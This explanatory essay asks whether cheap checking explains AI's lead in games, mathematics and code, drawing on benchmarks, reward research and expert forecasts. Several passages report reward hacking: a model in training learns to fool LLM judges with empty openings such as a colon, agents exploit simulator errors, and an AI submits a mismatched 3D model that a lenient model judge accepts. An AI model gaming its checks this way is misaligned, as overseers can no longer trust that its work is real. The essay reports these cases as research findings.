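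A player rated 1200 would score fewer than two points in a million games against Stockfish, which is rated 3547, according to the standard rating formula. Human and computer ratings aren't on quite the same scale, but no adjustment would change the conclusion. Newer models play better, and one that can run other programs could use Stockfish. But playing by itself, a general model in 2025 was weaker at chess than programs from the 1980s.

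Pokémon games need less calculation and more persistence. The player explores a large world, trains a team of creatures and wins eight badges, which takes a child perhaps 30 hours. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in Pokémon Red, while a model from the year before could not leave the first house. On Anthropic's public stream, Claude 3.7 kept getting lost in the same cave for days because it misread the screen and forgot where it had been.

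Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related Pokémon Blue that May. The first run took 813 hours and the second about 406, according to Google's technical report. An independent engineer had built tools that gave the model a map and information from the game's memory, and he improved them during the first run. The result therefore measures the model and its tools together, as in ARC-AGI-3.

In 2025 David Rubinstein and his colleagues also finished Pokémon Red, using specialised reinforcement learning. Their network had fewer than ten million weights, far fewer than a modern language model. They had to design rewards for exploring and for reaching particular events, and to simplify parts of the game. The language model needed less preparation because it already knew what a gym badge was and which types of creature beat which. A person with the same knowledge would still have finished many times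 faster.

### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

Developers would like to train models on open-ended work as they do on mathematics. One way is to divide the judgement into smaller questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI gave each question its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is:

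r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for using plain language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria gets 6/9, or 0.67. Training then proceeds much as it does with an answer key.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model in this way on medicine and science. It scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. Doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria, so these were independent of the training rubrics. But a language model applied them, and it could miss the same errors as the judge used in training.

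The best evidence from human judges predates 2025. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT showed that training against an imperfect reward model can produce outputs that people rate more highly. In the company's earlier work on summaries, however, human ratings rose at first and eventually fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect. They used one large reward model as the true standard, in place of people, and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained language models against the imitations and recorded the true score. It followed this curve:

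R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, the true score rises to about 3.1 when d is 10, then falls back to zero when d is 28. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment shows how the error grows but not when human readers would notice it.

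Yulai Zhao and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that language models that were checking answers often accepted a response containing only a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". They noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and began to produce these empty openings.

The Remote Labor Index gives a direct comparison between a model judge and people. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the finished files in professional software, and set its strictness so that it matched the human results for four earlier models. It then judged two newer ones:

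| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for telling whether a new version is better, but it was bad at deciding whether the work was good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that did not match it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model and look around, and current systems are bad at operating such software. For this kind of work, checking the result takes many of the same skills as producing it.

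A critic can help even if it would make a poor final judge. The same team found that results on the index improved when a second model reviewed the work and requested changes, though they didn't publish by how much. People made the final judgment, so a flaw the critic missed could still count against the system.

### Simulated offices and learned worlds

OSWorld 2.0 makes office work easier to check by setting it in a small artificial office, and other developers have begun to train models in similar ones. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), from the data company Surge AI, describes a simulated customer-support department with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders and other items, and 23 tools for working with them. Experts wrote the tasks and the criteria for success.

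After training there, the language model GLM 4.6 completed 36.8% of new tasks in the same department, up from 25.4%. It also improved on two tests created by other groups, by 7.4 percentage points on retail customer service and 6.8 on using many different tools, so its gains were not limited to one simulator. All these tests use artificial customers and prepared records, and real customers might respond differently.

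Simulators are slow to write by hand, and those for physical tasks tend to miss details like the way cloth folds. A learned world model instead uses recordings to predict what will happen after each action. MuZero learned to make such predictions for board games, but it could always correct them by playing the real game. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates an interactive world from a written description at 24 frames per second. DeepMind has tested game-playing agents in these worlds, but the worlds stay consistent for only a few minutes and allow a limited range of actions.

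A generated world also has no built-in rules for determining whether an agent succeeded, so a second model is usually needed to score it. If the world model wrongly lets a cup pass through a table, an agent can learn to exploit the error, much as OpenAI's boat-racing agent learned to circle a lagoon. Generated worlds should therefore be judged by whether practice in them improves an agent's performance elsewhere.

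Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of people playing *Minecraft* (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). Their agent, Dreamer 4, practised only inside this model and then played the actual game. It mined a diamond, which takes a long series of steps, in 0.7% of attempts, and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. These results come from the real game, so errors in the world model couldn't inflate them.

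In *Ctrl-World* (2025), Yanjiang Guo and colleagues had a robot arm's controller attempt tasks in a learned video model, kept the attempts that succeeded, and trained the controller to imitate them. They report a 44.7% improvement in success on the tasks they chose. The video model had learned from recordings of the same type of robot, and the tasks were short, such as picking up and moving objects. Prediction errors accumulate, so an hour of housework would be a much harder test for a learned simulator.

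## Does the history show that cheap checking causes a lead?

AI is further ahead in games and mathematics than in freelance work, and games and mathematics problems are also cheaper to check. But this doesn't show that cheap checking put them ahead. The argument that it did goes roughly like this:

1. A system that learns by trial and error needs many attempts and a score for each one.
2. Where results are cheap to check, developers can supply both at little cost.
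3. AI systems reached the level of the best people first in domains that were cheap to check.
4. No other feature of those domains explains this order as well.
5. So cheap checking caused their lead, and such domains will keep leading.

In experiments, only correct rewards gave a Qwen model steady gains on newer mathematics problems, which supports the claims about trial and error. The history of games fits the claim about which domains came first. The claim that nothing else explains this order equally well is weaker.

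### Benchmarks that nobody could score

Wei supports his "verifier's law" by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that benchmarks without his first four properties "would struggle to become popular". If researchers rarely build tests they can't score, most solved tests will be easy to score whether or not easy scoring helped AI solve them.

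Suppose there are 100 tasks, half of them easy to check, and AI can do 60% of each half. Researchers build benchmarks for 45 of the easy-to-check tasks and only 5 of the others. AI solves 27 easy-to-check benchmarks and 3 hard-to-check ones, so 90% of the solved benchmarks are easy to check, even though ease of checking made no difference to success. A fair test would compare the success rates of the two groups.

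The choice of test tasks can also hide a gap. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing evaluations include too few "fuzzy" tasks, where the goal is unclear or success is hard to judge. Its main example is HCAST, a set of tasks METR uses to estimate AI time horizons. If long software projects involve more fuzzy work than these tests do, AI is worse at such projects than its time horizon suggests.

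The best reply to the selection objection is that people have now paid to score work that is hard to check, and AI does much worse on some of it. Claude Fable 5, for example, solved most of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems but failed at most Remote Labor Index projects. So the gap is not only a result of which tests exist. But the tasks in the two tests also differ in length, file types and required software, and models did far better on GDPval, which people also judge.

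### Five games are not five independent cases

Checkers, backgammon, chess, Go and Atari are a small sample, and the programs that played them share many methods. DQN built on TD-Gammon, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in almost the same way, and MuZero extended AlphaZero's method to Atari. We learn less from one method that works in several similar games than we would from several separate discoveries.

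These games are also about equally easy to check, so we can't learn what happens when checking gets harder by comparing them. Something other than ease of checking must have caused the long delay between chess and Go.

A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the check. Paul Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by replacing the true reward with people's choices between short clips. This worked almost as well as the true reward for simulated robots and less consistently for Atari games. But a person can judge a two-second clip much more easily than a month of office work.

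### What else the leading domains have in common

Games, mathematics and code have several advantages besides easy checking. Their rules are complete or nearly complete, and a program can do the work without a body. Mathematics and code also have huge collections of human examples. Prestige drew early researchers to chess, and paying customers now draw AI developers to programming. Moravec's evolutionary explanation for why computers struggle with perception and movement doesn't involve checking.

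The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests the harm from errors as another cause in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He finds tools that research a question and write a report more useful than an agent that shops online, because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase. This example separates harm from ease of checking quite well, because it is easier to check whether an agent bought the right kettle than to check every claim in a long report.

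Large software projects may have their own advantage, which is that they are easy to divide up and delegate. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) argued that this is part of why AI does well on them, and expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to "a giant team of low-context humans".

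Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, provide some evidence of how closely these advantages go together. They had a language model rate almost 18,000 tasks from 894 US occupations for how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of the total, scored 0. The others received ratings from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how people can verify the result, whether software can simulate the setting cheaply, and how soon feedback arrives. The average rating S becomes a score out of 100:

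score = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with an average of 7 therefore scores 67. Data entry clerks had the highest average at 76, and dishwashers and stonemasons scored 0.

A single combined factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight ratings. Tasks that are easy to verify also tend to be easy to simulate and quick to give feedback, so even if these tasks improved fastest, it would be hard to tell which feature was responsible. Some of this overlap may be artificial, because the same model gave all eight ratings together.

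Across all occupations, the index's scores have a correlation of 0.91 with an earlier measure of how much language models could speed up each job, but the correlation fell to 0.38 when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out physical tasks. They have not yet compared their scores with actual automation, so the index is a prediction about which tasks AI can learn and doesn't show that checkable tasks improve faster. METR's comparison of benchmarks measured actual progress, but ease of checking didn't explain the largest gap it found.

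Someone who believes cheap checking caused the lead can reply that some of these rival causes work through checking. Complete rules make an exact score possible, and digital work makes it easy to try many times. Money may also go to tasks where companies can measure improvement. This reply is good for rules and digital form, but weaker for the supply of human examples, which helped language models before developers had any good way to score a conversation.

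### Why factoring is easy to check and hard to learn

Alperen Keles gives factoring as a counterexample to the idea that AI will get better at anything it can check. Factoring a number means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it. A computer can check an answer with one multiplication, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to factor very large numbers, and much of modern encryption depends on that difficulty.

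When factoring a number, a wrong answer gives almost no help in finding the right one. For example, 899 is 29 × 31. The guess 17 × 53 gives 901, only 2 too high, but neither number is a factor of 899. The guess 29 × 37 gives 1,073, which is 174 too high, even though 29 is a factor. Giving half credit for one correct factor wouldn't help either, since anyone who has found 29 can get 31 by division.

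Keles concludes that "verifiable progress" matters most. In games and programming, a learner can compare two attempts and see which was better. He goes too far when he suggests that no known method is essentially faster than trying possibilities one at a time. The number field sieve factors large numbers much faster than that, although mathematicians found it by studying numbers, not by collecting failed guesses.

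Information theory gives a rough measure of what a yes-or-no check can teach. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information from one check, in bits, is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Chance of success | Information from one check |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits |

When the chance of success is one in a million, about 47,000 checks give as much information as one evenly matched game. Self-play keeps a chess program near the top of this table because its opponent is about as good as it is. The result of a chess game can therefore be very informative, while checking whether a guess is right is almost useless for factoring a large number.

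Wei could answer that factoring lacks his fifth property, continuous reward, but a single game of chess lacks it too. He could also point out that his law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". That is reasonable if we can tell which tasks are possible without relying on whether AI has solved them; otherwise, the law can never be wrong. A more useful answer is to change the task to writing a program that factors numbers. A computer can score the program by how fast it runs, which gives a learner small improvements to find.

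A more informative check may also be less accurate. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared two ways of scoring AI systems on long data-analysis tasks. Only 5.9% of attempts passed an exact check of the final result, while 94.2% received some credit when language models scored them against a rubric. The rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with how often a model passed the exact check on the same task, and only 34.2% of attempts in the top tenth of rubric scores passed it. Rubrics would give a learner a training signal on nearly every attempt, but heavy training on them could reward work that still fails the exact check.

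### Different reasons why a task is hard to check

Many discussions treat hard-to-check tasks as one group, but they can be hard to check for quite different reasons:

| Difficulty | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree about what is good | A pop song | Agreed criteria, if they capture what people like |
| A right answer exists, but the checker doesn't have it | A competition problem without its answer key | An answer key or a formal proof |
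| The result depends on later events | A diet | More time or a reliable simulation |
| The goal is unclear at the start | Improving a company's software | Questions to the client during the work |

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* separates tasks on which people disagree from those with an agreed answer, and notes that an agreed answer may still be impractical to compute. Factoring is an example of such a task.

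An answer key can make a task look easier to check than it is. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking the answer to a competition problem without the key is almost as hard as solving it. A model can train on problems with keys and then face a new problem without one. Even when a whole problem is hard to check, parts of it may be easy to check, so Kim suggests that an AI system could write its own tests for those parts as it works.

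In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham distinguishes questions settled by human judgement from those that can be settled only by evidence from the outside world. A language model may be able to predict with little compute whether readers will find an argument clear, but it can't learn whether a new drug works just by reading. Better AI judges should therefore help much more with clarity than with drug trials.

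### What experts expected in 2016

Forecasts offer a partial test because they record what experts expected before knowing the results. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 responded. For each of 32 milestones, a random group of at least 24 respondents estimated when AI would be able to reach it.

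Levermore (2023) reviewed all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten. Neither study rated how easy the tasks are to check. The ratings in the last column of this table are original to this comparison and apply Wei's properties:

| Milestone | Forecast (50% chance) | Outcome | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | Low |
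| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Not by February 2023 | High |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | Medium: tests don't measure clarity |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed | High |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | Reached by February 2023 | Low |
| Beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have | 2034 | Not by February 2023 | High, but practice is limited |
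| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Very probably reached | Medium: proofs need grading |
| Routinely produce and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Partly reached | Medium: a program can't judge importance |

Robots from Physical Intelligence folded laundry in 2025, but the survey's milestone also requires them to match a shop employee's speed and quality. The Putnam entry is an inference from language models' gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and their later results on harder problems. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. Its author at first thought that AI had clearly proved the forecast wrong, then found the case more ambiguous. The survey's mathematics milestone is also more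 demanding, since AI must choose the theorems itself and do this routinely.

People disagree about whether the Atari milestone has been reached because they interpret it differently. Agent57 beat a human baseline in all 57 standard games in 2020. In *Atari early*, AI Impacts judged it more likely than not that a well-resourced laboratory could already reach the milestone, ahead of the forecast. Levermore judged in 2023 that nobody had reached it.

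These eight tasks show no clear relationship between ease of checking and early success. The Putnam result came decades early, which fits Wei's law fairly well, but AI also gave good answers to questions with no definite answer more than three years early, which does not fit. Across all 32 milestones, Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly than expected in games and robotics. By his count, AI had reached all three question-answering milestones but only one of the seven game-playing milestones, winning at poker.

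That comparison is somewhat unfair to games. Computers had already won at chess and Go, so the survey covered harder achievements, and three of its seven game-playing milestones limited how much the AI could practice. By the survey's estimate, Lee had played 50,000 games of Go and AlphaGo 100 million. The respondents had just seen AlphaGo win, but they thought AI would not have an even chance of winning with a human's amount of practice until 2034. They evidently thought that unlimited practice mattered a lot, even when the scoring stayed exact.

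Forecast errors are also a flawed test of checking's effect. If respondents already believed that checkable tasks would come first, they would have given those tasks earlier dates. AI could then master the tasks exactly on time, leaving no forecast error, even if checking had a large effect. The errors mainly show whether respondents gave checking too much or too little weight.

The experts did have some idea of the order in which the milestones would be reached. Levermore calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. The survey scored 0.21, which worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly assigned the forecasts to different milestones. But the forecast dates depended on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues combined two versions and got 17.6 years for Go,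 while the version Levermore used gave 8.5 years.

### Will the gap last?

In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. Some researchers expect the gap to last because developers can give reliable rewards only where they can check the results. Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. Karpathy expects AI to lag on tasks that developers can't check, because progress there depends on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other training. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, also expects AI's abilities to remain extremely uneven.

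Ryan Greenblatt made a more specific prediction in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He expects that by the end of the year AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He argues that such checks help because developers can train AI on these tasks and the finished system can keep testing and correcting its own work. METR's current tasks are far too short to confirm a time horizon that long.

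Exact checks may also continue to need less computation than AI judges, even as the judges improve. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) studied how many answers a system must generate when an imperfect verifier chooses among them. It measures how well the verifier's scores match the true ones with a number ρ, where 1 is a perfect match. Under a simple formula, matching a perfect verifier's choice from N answers takes N^(1/ρ²) answers. With N = 16 and ρ = 0.5, that is 16⁴, or 65,536. In experiments, the number needed was 8 to 24 times smaller than the formula predicts, but that would still be thousands of answers instead of 16. Improving the verifier was still worthwhile because it made the system harder to fool.

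One of the three main arguments that the gap will shrink is that skills spread from one kind of task to another. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from real jobs. It found broad improvement across the tasks, not sudden gains on tasks of a particular length, and predicts that further change will be gradual and widespread. This fits the idea that skills spread, but the result is more about how long tasks are than how easy they are to check. AI could also improve at all tasks without the gap shrinking.

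Another argument is that better attempts make partial credit possible. If a research task has ten requirements and every attempt meets none of them, a checklist gives all the attempts the same score and the model learns nothing. Once some attempts meet two requirements and others meet four, the same checklist can guide training. *RLVP* (2026) supports this argument, but with the condition that rewarding partial progress helps only if the model can already make some. It recommends checking before training how much scores vary within a group of attempts. It also finds that programs are often better at spotting bad moves than at measuring progress, so penalties for bad moves can help when every attempt fails.

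The third argument is that AI judges will improve. Cunningham suggests that language models may be improving faster at refereeing papers than at writing them, which would make good work easier to recognise, whoever produced it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a checklist much like a rubric, but combines several judgements of each item.

However, AI judges tend to be weakest on the tasks where they are most needed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that language models judged solutions more accurately on the types of problem they were better at solving. If models keep improving at a task, their judgement of it should improve too, but a model that is bad at a task will probably be a bad judge of it. For example, the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was much too lenient with newer models.

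The gap should shrink only if time horizons on hard-to-check work grow faster than those on mathematics and code. Otherwise it should last, even if models improve at both. It could take years to see which is happening. If one domain's horizon is 100 times longer and doubles every four months, a domain whose horizon doubles every three months would need more than six and a half years to catch up. For a fair measurement, people would have to keep scoring the hard-to-check work, because an AI judge that became more lenient could make the gap appear to close.
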